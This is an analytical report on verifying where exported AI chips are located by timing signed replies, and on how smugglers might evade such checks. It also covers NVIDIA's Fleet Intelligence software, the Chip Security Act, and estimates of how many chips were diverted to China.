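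The gain in speed is easier to confirm. *Demonstration of Beyond Terabit/s/λ Nonlinearity-free Transmission over the Hollow-core Fibre* (2024) reports that signals arrived about 1.6 microseconds per km sooner than in ordinary fibre, in a laboratory test and a field trial. Over a distance of 600 km, that shortens the round trip by about 1.9 ms.

Satellites are a limited threat near a border because the signal has to travel up and back down. A signal relayed by a satellite 550 km up travels about 1,265 km to reach a chip 600 km away. A link through a satellite at that height is faster than a perfectly straight glass fibre only when the two ends are more than about 1,000 km apart. Geostationary satellites are so high that the round trip takes almost half a second.

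IAPS also points out that converting a signal from fibre to laser or radio and back takes time, and that the verifier could look for an odd route using traceroute or Internet providers' records. Such checks could expose a careless owner, but they are weaker against someone who runs the private link and so controls what its equipment reports.

Honest owners can use better links as well. If the fibre from a chip near Gdansk to the landmark were only 1.1 times as long as the straight line, the 44 km limit would become 61 km. An owner whose chips keep causing false alarms might find a better link cheaper than repeated inspections.

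### A landmark at the data centre

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a private 5G cell at every approved site, because the best place for a landmark is right beside the chip. The cell's base station would serve as the landmark, and a licensed mobile carrier or another neutral operator would run the cell. The design would also add a 5G radio, which today's AI chips lack, to each chip's package so that the timed messages wouldn't pass through the server's main processor.

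With the distance close to zero, only the variation in reply times remains. Devices on an ordinary 5G network have to wait their turn to transmit, and in simulations, round trips to honest devices took about 27 to 57 ms. The verifier has to allow for the slow replies, which gives a cheater time to relay messages to a distant chip.

Rajaraman and colleagues set the time limit, $T$, so that 99.9% of honest replies meet it. If the fastest honest reply takes $T_{min}$, a cheater using glass fibre can hide a distance of

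$d_{hide} = 100\,(T - T_{min})$

in km and ms. On ordinary 5G the gap was 39.28 ms, enough to hide more than 3,900 km. They then simulated a 5G service designed for fast, reliable control of machines, and the gap fell to 2.60 ms, or 260 km. With that service, the verifier rejected every simulated reply from a chip at the other end of a 300 km fibre.

That result depends on the cheater using ordinary glass fibre, which adds 3 ms over 300 km and back, more than the gap. Hollow-core fibre or radio would add only about 2 ms, so some replies could pass. A signal at vacuum light speed could travel 390 km and back in a gap of 2.60 ms.

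A cell of this kind in Seoul could therefore rule out Qingdao as the chip's location, but one in Gdansk could not rule out Kaliningrad, even with the landmark in the same building as the chip. The simulation was also easier than a real site, because it had one device in a cell with no other traffic, whereas a real cell might serve thousands of chips. But the simulator lacked two features of fast 5G that should reduce the delay, so the real gap could be smaller or larger.

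#### Honest chips that miss the limit

If 99.9% of replies meet the limit, a chip that the verifier checks every minute would still miss it more than once a day on average. PowerCATS, an earlier design that sends its timed messages over the power line, erases the chip's key after a failed check, which would eventually disable honest chips.

Rajaraman and colleagues instead use *execution leases*, which let a chip run for a short period after each check it passes. A chip that misses a check stops when its lease expires and starts again after it next passes. The verifier flags a chip only if it misses at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. If misses are independent, the chance of flagging an honest chip in any one set of 1,000 checks is about one in a million. The real chance is probably higher, because network trouble tends to cause several misses in a row.

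If a landmark's time limit is based on its distance to the border, no chip on the forbidden side can meet it even once, so a chip on the permitted side has to meet it only once. The relevant uncertainty is then the delay in the fastest of many replies, which may be much less than 2.60 ms.

### The time a chip needs to sign

Signing time also adds uncertainty, and subtracting too much of it can cause a large error. If the verifier allows 10 ms for signing but the owner gets the chip to reply in 0.1 ms, a distance bound based on the speed of light in glass fibre is 990 km too short. Using the speed of light in a vacuum, it is 1,485 km too short, more than the distance from Osaka to Shanghai.

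Current attestation systems take much longer than 10 ms:

| Source | What the system did | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues | Attested an NVIDIA H200 and an Intel processor | 1.16 s | 31 ms |
| *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* | Attested an NVIDIA GPU and the secure virtual machine using it | 8.3 s | Not given |
| *TPM-Attest* | Produced one signed report on an ordinary computer, without a GPU | 2.10 s | 110 ms |

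*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) repeated its measurement 100 times with both ends of the exchange on one server, so the 1.16 seconds include no network delay. The standard deviation alone corresponds to 4,700 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) also averaged over 100 runs, but used an attestation service over a web connection. *TPM-Attest* (2026) measured the security module found in many ordinary computers, and is useful mainly for comparison.

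If the verifier doesn't subtract processing time, even the fastest of these systems gives a bound of 174,000 km, which is too large to rule out any location on Earth. Subtracting the average processing time makes the bound thousands of km too short when a chip happens to run slightly fast.

None of the three isolates the time an AI chip takes to sign. Attestation includes a lot of other work because its usual purpose is to show that the chip is running approved firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes an NVIDIA chip's signed report as 64 records whose useful content is mostly hashes of firmware and settings. The verifier compares these with a list of allowed values, and also checks the chip's certificates and whether anyone has revoked them. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so a delay of a second or two doesn't matter much for its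 intended use.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* suggests saving time by reusing attestation reports. A location check can't reuse replies, because each one has to depend on a new challenge.

The landmark could instead finish the full attestation first, agree on a temporary key with the chip, and then time a much simpler exchange. Rajaraman and colleagues allow about 10 microseconds for the chip to encrypt and authenticate such a reply. At vacuum speed this adds only 1.5 km to the bound, so the verifier can avoid the problem by not subtracting any processing time. The temporary key must also stay inside the AI chip, out of reach of the server's main processor.

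### If the key leaves the chip

The discussion so far assumes that the cheating owner has a fast connection but no copy of the key. Research from 2025 and 2026 on secure enclaves (the protected parts of processors that hold such keys) implies that a verifier shouldn't rely on current commercial hardware to keep a secret from a skilled owner with physical access.

Once the owner has copied the key, the 2009 impossibility proof applies, and neither a stricter time limit nor more landmarks can show where the chip is.

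An owner who cheats with a fast link needs only one strand of dark fibre for a whole data centre, but one who copies keys has to extract a separate key from every AI chip. If extraction takes laboratory work on each chip, someone with 10,000 smuggled chips has to pay for that work 10,000 times and may ruin some of the chips. If a software flaw exposes the keys, copying all 10,000 costs hardly more than copying one.

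The usefulness of a copied key also depends on which key it is. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an NVIDIA chip derives the *attestation key*, which signs its reports, from a secret built into its hardware and measurements of its firmware. Updating the firmware should therefore change the attestation key. By requiring updates, a verifier could eventually make a stolen attestation key useless, but this wouldn't work if the owner had obtained the built-in secret.

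Old chips are another source of keys. Maarten Bron of Keysight, which makes electronic test equipment, told Semiconductor Engineering that someone who extracted the identifying secrets from a decommissioned chip could in theory make another processor pass for it. Removing scrapped chips from the registry would help if owners reported them, but an owner who wants to reuse a chip's identity has a good reason not to report it.

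### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose replacing stored keys with fingerprints that come from small manufacturing differences between chips. In their test program, an AI chip's processing units repeatedly race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, and the program records that order as the chip's fingerprint.

A fixed fingerprint would be no better than a password, since the owner could record it and replay it. So the program starts from a *seed*, a number that determines which parts of the chip take part in each race and how long they wait. A different seed gives a different fingerprint. The scheme has two stages:

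1. **Registration.** Before selling a chip, the manufacturer runs the program with many random seeds and stores the results.
2. **Verification.** A landmark later sends one of those seeds, times the reply, and compares the fingerprint with the stored one. It uses each seed only once.

Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented NVIDIA H200s, running each of two seeds ten times on every chip, for 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs for registration and the other two for verification. Comparing one new run with all of the stored ones identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two new runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval down to 98.5%. In a separate test with eight chips and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

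This is good evidence that chips of the same model differ measurably, but much weaker evidence that the method would work for export control. Tee and Happel expect that a larger system would need more runs per chip. They also don't know yet whether a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts, ageing and temperature changes. If it doesn't, honest owners' chips would cause false alarms.

Registration looks practical. Checking a chip every week for five years would need 260 seeds. With eight runs per seed at 2.9 seconds per run, registration would take about an hour and 40 minutes per chip.

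Timing is a bigger problem, because the timed reply has to include the whole 2.9-second run. An owner who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 ms, enough time for light in a vacuum to travel 4,350 km and back. To keep the uncertainty to half a millisecond, as in the Gdansk and Seoul examples, the verifier would have to know the fastest possible running time to within about 0.02%.

Tee and Happel acknowledge this, and add that the method fails if an owner can simulate the chip well enough to reproduce its fingerprint. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs and keeping some secret, so that an owner who has defeated the known ones can't be sure of passing the next challenge. That might deter owners who fear discovery, but it doesn't prove the method is secure.

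Alpay and Alpay fingerprint a chip by measuring how long each part of it takes to reach different areas of memory. One chip's fingerprint stayed very stable during six hours of heavy use. But they compared fingerprints only between different products, and they rely on earlier research for the claim that two chips of the same model would have different fingerprints.

They also argue that the fingerprint prevents relay attacks because a nearby proxy can't reproduce it. But their experiment measured the fingerprint and the location separately. The RIPE Atlas devices timed the server's response to a network connection, without involving the AI chip. The final record contains hashes of both results, which show that the results haven't been altered since, but not that they came from the same place. A server in a permitted country could answer the connections while a chip somewhere else produced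 the fingerprint.

Closing that gap would require a fast fingerprint that is part of the timed reply. For a 1% speed-up to save no more than half a millisecond, the run could take at most 50 ms, about one fifty-eighth of the time Tee and Happel's program takes now.

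## Prototypes, NVIDIA's software and draft laws (2025 to 2026)

In 2025, Transformer reported a successful demonstration of delay-based location verification on NVIDIA's H100, an export-controlled chip that vendors at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling. The landmarks were on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centres.

Transformer doesn't name the developers or give their measurements. Its report is evidence that an H100 can prove its identity to a server that times the reply. It doesn't show how small the distance bound was, how often a chip at its declared location would fail the check, or whether someone could defeat the system with a private link or a copied key. If the developers timed a full attestation, which took more than a second on an H200 in tests by Schambach and colleagues, the bound would have included the whole Earth.

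A verifier that rents landmarks in this way has to trust the cloud company's account of where they are. Cloud customers usually choose a region, not a building. If a landmark could be up to 50 km from its assumed position, the verifier has to add 50 km to every bound it measures from there. This would hardly matter in Perth, which is far from any other country. In Gdansk, where Russian territory begins about 65 km away, the verifier could use the landmark to show that a chip was outside Russia only if the original bound was under 15 km.

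Campaigners for a legal requirement treat the H100 work as proof that the technology is ready. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites working prototypes on the H100. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) calls the method one of the most promising solutions. Both are right that someone has built it, but a working prototype doesn't show how well the method works against a dishonest owner.

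### NVIDIA's monitoring software

Reuters (2025) reported on 10 December that NVIDIA had built its own location verification technology. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* reported that NVIDIA had been demonstrating it privately for some months. The technology was optional software for data-centre operators who wanted to monitor their GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips NVIDIA sells for AI). NVIDIA told Wccftech that the software could help indicate which country a chip was in.

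NVIDIA now offers the software free of charge under the name Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA's technical description explains how it works:

1. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server.
2. The agent collects data about the server, its GPUs and its network connections, including power use, temperature and errors. It sends these data to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs.
3. On chips that support attestation, the agent also obtains signed measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings.
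4. A second NVIDIA service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This happens once a day, or whenever the operator asks.
5. The operator sees the results on a dashboard and can download them as a report.

None of these steps measures distance. NVIDIA's description doesn't mention landmark servers or round-trip times, and it gives no accuracy figure and no results from tests against an owner who tries to deceive the system. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* reports that, according to NVIDIA, the location comes from network data and system settings, not GPS. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the tool uses communications latency. If it does, its precision depends on details that NVIDIA's description leaves out, such as where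 the landmark servers are, what signal speed the calculation assumes, and whether the GPU or the host server's CPU sends the timed reply.

Unless NVIDIA times the daily signed report, a chip in Shanghai can produce it just as easily as a chip in Singapore, so the only evidence of location comes from the server and its network, which the owner controls. Fleet Intelligence, as NVIDIA describes it, therefore provides a strong identity check, but the strength of its location check is unknown. That may be enough for an operator looking for its own misplaced chips, since it has no reason to falsify the location data.

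NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that operators can see what it collects. This should reassure operators who worry about spying, but it gives less reassurance to export-control officials, who would need to know that the data from a particular server are genuine.

#### Older chips

Fleet Intelligence can monitor NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of data-centre GPUs, but it supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, it can therefore report a chip's temperature but cannot obtain cryptographic proof of which chip it is.

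The limit appears to come from the service rather than the hardware, since the 2025 demonstration used an H100's ability to prove its identity and Schambach and colleagues attested an H200. NVIDIA might be able to extend attestation to these chips with a software change. Until then, the tool's strongest check does not cover a generation of chips that smugglers have already traded in large numbers.

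### The requirement for neoclouds

Fleet Intelligence was largely optional until NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require non-US neoclouds to use it. NVIDIA says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Tavenner cites an estimate that 450,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, and the tool covers less than a quarter of that number. Most of the covered chips belong to customers who volunteered, and these are unlikely to include smugglers.

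NVIDIA hasn't said when neoclouds must comply, which chips the rule covers or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). NVIDIA also hasn't said whether BIS will receive any data outside an audit. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether the requirement is a condition of sale that NVIDIA will enforce or mainly a change in paperwork.

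Choosing neoclouds leaves out many of the likely smugglers. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country, which imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. Such a company may never switch the chips on, so it would have nothing to enrol. A neocloud could also enrol most of its chips and divert the rest.

In both cases, the useful evidence is that a chip is missing. If NVIDIA or BIS knows that a company bought 10,000 chips and only 7,000 appear in Fleet Intelligence, it can ask about the other 3,000, even if the tool's location estimates are poor. NVIDIA runs the service and has its own sales records, so it could already make part of this comparison. But it may not know who has the chips it sold through intermediaries. The central registry that Avellar and Grunewald recommend would supply this information.

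Because NVIDIA controls the service, BIS also has to trust NVIDIA. BIS could instead run some landmarks itself or have an independent body run them.

NVIDIA will keep inspecting customers' sites, and it says it is applying new US remote-access rules worldwide. The rules took effect on 19 November, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. They require a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies in countries that can't buy the chips themselves. A location check can't detect this remote use, because a chip can stay in Malaysia while a Chinese company uses it over the Internet.

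#### Huang's testimony

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee three days after the announcement. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that NVIDIA had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government would have to work together. The statement doesn't explain how the tool finds a chip's location or how accurate it is, and it doesn't mention the Chip Security Act, the main bill on the subject.

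Under questioning, Huang told the committee's chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reports that Huang told reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of smuggling. As recently as October 2026, NVIDIA had called the diversion of controlled products insignificant. Huang's concession removes one argument against location checks, that there is no smuggling to address, but it doesn't establish how well any particular check would work.

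### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, sponsored the Senate version, and eight representatives from both parties introduced the House version on 15 May. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill would require chip makers to add location-verification technology to their chips before exporting them.

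One of the House sponsors was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. He had earlier told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The act would make only location checks an immediate requirement. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would require location verification within 180 days of becoming law, and then a study of whether further security measures are feasible. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

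The 2025 bill didn't specify how companies should verify location, according to Transformer. CSIS mentions periodic check-ins with a server as one possibility. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) cites a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report that the draft would accept facility inspections, attestations by the company or ping-based signals.

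"Attestation" here means a declaration by people at a company, not a chip's signature. If the final law accepts any of the three methods, an exporter could comply without measuring round-trip times. A smuggler willing to build replica servers for inspectors would probably also sign a false declaration.

"Ping-based" also needs a definition. Bot Mutiny describes a GPU that sends its location when it comes online. A self-reported location, which IAPS's method doesn't use, could be as unreliable as a GPS reading. A law meant to require a distance bound would have to specify that trusted servers time a signed reply, and state the assumed signal speed.

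#### From committee to the defence bill

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the government to explore location verification for advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a version of the act in March 2026.

Supporters next tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Congress almost always passes this bill, so it often carries measures that might not get a vote of their own. In July 2026, a package of amendments to the Senate's version was due to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The article relied on unnamed sources and warned that much could still change.

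By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had passed only the Armed Services Committee, as Cooper and Burke show in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). In November senators were still considering adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the Senate version. Voltgrid News reported on 30 November that lawmakers were still considering the act, so at the start of December 2026 no federal law required AI chips to verify their location. Even if the Senate adds the act to its bill, both chambers have to agree on a final text, and the list of accepted methods could change again.

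### Objections and replies

#### Whether it is feasible

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the technology trade group TechNet and other industry bodies asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation, and said the act might cost too much without achieving its goals. In March 2026 SIA, whose members include NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

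Foster says that NVIDIA told him otherwise in private. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives never put anything in writing, but that when technical safeguards came up, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's requests to confirm this, so the only source is Foster, a lawmaker who supports the bill. His account is plausible, though, because the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes NVIDIA as having said that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology was already in NVIDIA's chips.

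Foster and SIA may both be right, because a company can build a location check without knowing whether it is reliable. An H100 can respond to a landmark server, so the basic exchange is feasible. But SIA can still fairly call a worldwide system "untested" when that system has to accept chips that are in their declared locations and reject diverted ones.

The trade associations also said that the technology needed validation "at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. NVIDIA could gather that evidence through Fleet Intelligence by adding a timed, signed reply on some of the 100,000 GPUs that already use the service, choosing sites whose locations inspectors have confirmed, and publishing the results.

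Such a trial would show how many false alarms to expect. In the main *BFT-PoLoc* tests, 5% of honest provers failed even with 450 landmarks. At that rate, 5,000 of 100,000 chips would fail. But chips in one data centre share a connection and would tend to fail together, so the failures might come from only a few sites. An inspector or a better-placed landmark could then clear thousands of chips at once. A trial with honest owners wouldn't measure how often chips pass when they are not where their owners claim. To measure that, NVIDIA would have to let independent researchers try to make a distant chip pass.

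#### Time and cost

Some critics say that 180 days is too short because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. Petrie replies that the necessary key is already in NVIDIA's processors. Transformer reports that IAPS estimated the work could take as little as six months, but even that would use up the full 180 days and leave no time for a large trial. If the law also accepts inspections and declarations, companies short of time might choose those weaker methods.

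In 2024, IAPS estimated that the landmark servers would cost less than $1 million. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest figure is small compared with the $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips that reached China in three months, according to a Financial Times investigation. Cost is therefore a weak objection to the landmarks, although these figures don't include investigating alarms.

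#### Backdoors and kill switches

In 2025, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about NVIDIA's chips, particularly the H20, a less powerful model designed for the Chinese market. Transformer links the concerns to the proposed US tracking law. NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors (hidden ways for outsiders to gain access) or kill switches (ways to disable a chip remotely), and argued that both would be bad ideas.

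A chip can sign a timed reply without giving the landmark access to the owner's data or control over the chip. The reply does reveal roughly where the chip is, and any new firmware could accidentally introduce a security flaw. An owner who worries about surveillance has more reason to object to Fleet Intelligence, which continuously sends NVIDIA details of how the machines are running. NVIDIA says the Fleet Intelligence agent only reads data and can't change the server's settings.

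The kill-switch objection is much stronger against proposals that go beyond checking location, such as region locking, which slows or stops a chip that fails its check. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a valid licence before it could connect. Whoever issued the licences could disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence. Foster's plans give Chinese officials and other foreign buyers some reason to suspect that a location check is the first step towards such a system.

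#### Losing foreign customers

If foreign governments distrust chips that report their location, they may buy from Chinese companies such as Huawei instead. The US would then lose both sales and its means of checking where the chips are. Transformer notes that Huawei remains far behind in quality and scale, so few buyers of the most advanced chips could switch soon. That could change as Chinese manufacturing improves.

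NVIDIA has reason to worry about its customers' trust, but its own software requirement weakens this argument against the act. Neoclouds in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore will have to install software that sends NVIDIA far more information than a signed reply to a landmark would contain. If they keep buying NVIDIA's chips anyway, a simple timing check is unlikely to stop them.

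## How much diversion the checks would catch (2026 assessments)

Customers' objections matter less if location checks would find few smuggled chips. In 2026, researchers at CSET and IAPS each assessed how useful the checks would be, but neither team could know how many chips smugglers divert.

### How many chips reach China

Chinese AI developers have good reason to want American chips. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. The paper also cites six news outlets that independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling in 2024, including one $120 million order of servers containing 2,400 H100s.

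The most detailed estimate of total diversion is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China.

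Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China. In the first, its researchers added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. In the second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then allowed for chips that bypass these sellers. This gave a median of about 700,000.

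The biggest unknown at the export stage is what share of smuggling becomes public. Epoch AI used a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, partly because investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud at similar rates. A share of 10% would mean ten diverted chips for each publicly known one, while 80% would mean 1.25.

Two earlier estimates are lower but have wide, overlapping ranges. One is by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for CNAS, and the other by Aqib Zakaria for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The ranges in the table are 90% confidence intervals.

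| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's researchers reused parts of the CNAS model, so the similarity of these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

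Trade records show much less diversion. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 56 restricted NVIDIA chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 per chip, those shipments would contain fewer than 500 chips. Such records are good evidence that particular chips were diverted, but they give little idea of the total.

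Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. One is the Super Micro case, with about 80,000 chips. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, but nobody has proved in court that the other 50,000 went to China. If most smuggling happens on this scale, a location check could be valuable even if it only detected when thousands of chips were missing from one company.

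### CSET's comparison

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation included GPS, ping-based checks and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

Physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four of CSET's criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that every other method fell short on security, and that some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. For example, Avellar and Grunewald warn that during a video check, an owner could replace the live camera feed with an AI-generated one.

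The CSET team compared the two methods that passed, ping-based checks and physical inspections, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In every scenario, ping-based checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

This result holds under more than one set of assumptions, but it doesn't show which method finds more chips in total. In a hypothetical case where ping-based checks find 100 diverted chips for $10 million and inspections find 300 for $60 million, the ping-based checks find twice as many chips per dollar, but the inspections find three times as many chips. The detection rates are also simulated, since nobody has yet tried a working system on real smugglers.

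Ping-based checks would probably be cheaper than inspections, partly because the same landmark servers can check any number of chips, while inspectors have to travel to each new site. At the later IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, the servers would cost $25 to $125 per chip per year for 100,000 chips, and a tenth of that for a million. CSET also concludes that ping-based checks scale better as companies deploy more chips, and describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial".

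The CSET team expects location checks to give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added cost might deter some smuggling, but nobody can know how much. The report also warns that the checks have "significant shortcomings" that limit their net value and have received too little attention.

CSET therefore recommends starting with a test period in which companies choose their own methods, after which BIS could require whichever worked best. Feldgoise added that the methods should meet all four criteria, which currently leaves only ping-based checks and physical inspections. A company's signed declaration that its chips haven't moved wouldn't be enough.

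### Why IAPS rates the method higher

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of delay-based checks as "high", the same rating they give on-site inspections. They suggest running the checks continuously as a first line of detection, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. The CSET team similarly proposes ping-based checks, with inspections to follow up leads, so the two teams disagree more about how well this approach would work than about what to do.

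| | CSET | Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| View of ping-based checks | The best option along with inspections, but with significant shortcomings | High effectiveness |
| Basis for the view | Four criteria, then a simulation of costs and detections | The authors' judgement |
| Video inspections | Fail the criteria | Medium effectiveness |
| Sending chips to inspectors | Fails the criteria | High effectiveness |
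| Who should run the landmark servers | A third party certified by BIS | Chip manufacturers |

Part of the difference comes from the teams' aims. Avellar and Grunewald were compiling a list of measures the US could introduce in about a year, and left out any that didn't seem worthwhile. The CSET team was asking whether location verification was worth pursuing at all, so it had more reason to emphasise the drawbacks.

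The "high" rating also seems generous by Avellar and Grunewald's own definition. They consider three kinds of adversary, including well-resourced organisations linked to a state. A method gets a "high" rating if it is difficult for all of them to evade, and a "medium" rating if a sophisticated adversary has a way around it. But they say that an owner could use dark fibre to make a chip appear somewhere else, and that someone who gained control of a landmark server could falsify its measurements. Those sound like ways around the check for a sophisticated adversary, which would make the rating "medium". Vacuum-speed bounds would block the dark-fibre route, but they would cause more false alarms.

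The disagreement about who should run the servers matters because a chip manufacturer profits from sales that a strict check might prevent. CSET wants a certified third party to run the servers to avoid this conflict of interest. It also wants a single organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. The IAPS plan, in which BIS prompts exporters or users to start a check, is simpler to set up, but BIS has to know whom to ask.

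### The replica servers

Both teams rely on inspections to settle doubtful cases, but the 2026 Super Micro indictment suggests that inspections can fail too. Prosecutors allege that the defendants, who included an executive and another senior employee, conspired to send servers to China through a front company. According to Epoch AI's summary, the front company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, more than it could store or use. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone.

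When inspectors came to look for the servers, the defendants allegedly showed them non-working replicas. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant is accused of posing as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. They recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet, examine labels for signs of tampering, and make sure the equipment works.

A stronger test, which they mention in a footnote, is to have a chip prove its identity cryptographically while it is running. A replica with the right sticker has no secret key, so it can't sign the inspector's challenge. The inspector could run this test on a random sample of servers.

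A ping-based check might have exposed the replicas without a site visit, because none of them could have replied to a landmark. The real chips could have replied from China, but their replies would have arrived too late to pass. The defendants would have had to explain why thousands of servers that appeared to be installed and working never passed a check.

Inspecting one data centre also can't reveal a second one that nobody has declared. Avellar and Grunewald compare chip inspections with those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which concentrated on particular facilities in Iraq and failed to detect the country's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. The agency now looks at a wide range of information about a whole country. For chips, that information could include sales records.

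### What a reply time can't show

#### Chips in transit

A smuggler can divert a chip in transit, before its first check. US officials have hidden tracking devices in some shipments, but Outlook Business' *US Embeds Location Trackers in AI Chip Shipments to Curb Illegal Diversions* reports that people in the Chinese trade routinely search diverted shipments for them. In one court case, alleged smugglers warned each other to "look carefully" for trackers.

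It would help more to require every exported chip to contact a landmark by a deadline, say within 60 days of shipping. A diverted chip would then show up as a missed deadline, although by that time it could be in use in China. For this to work, BIS would need to know that the chip existed and who had it. CNAS (2025) recommended that BIS require notification whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner, which would provide this information.

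#### Chips that are off or offline

A chip may fail to respond for innocent reasons, such as being broken, in storage as a spare, or in a high-security data centre with no Internet connection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the Chip Security Act would accept periodic on-site audits from such data centres instead, but an owner could then falsely claim that a data centre is offline to avoid the timing check.

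The number of silent chips can help distinguish faults from smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-centre GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a company with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, so a similar number of silent chips would be unremarkable, but 3,000 would need an explanation.

BIS could also check silent chips through *random return requests*, which Avellar and Grunewald propose. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. This works for chips that are switched off. The requests are much better at finding large diversions than small ones. If 30% of a company's chips are missing, ten requests have a 97% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, it takes about 300 requests to have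 a 95% chance.

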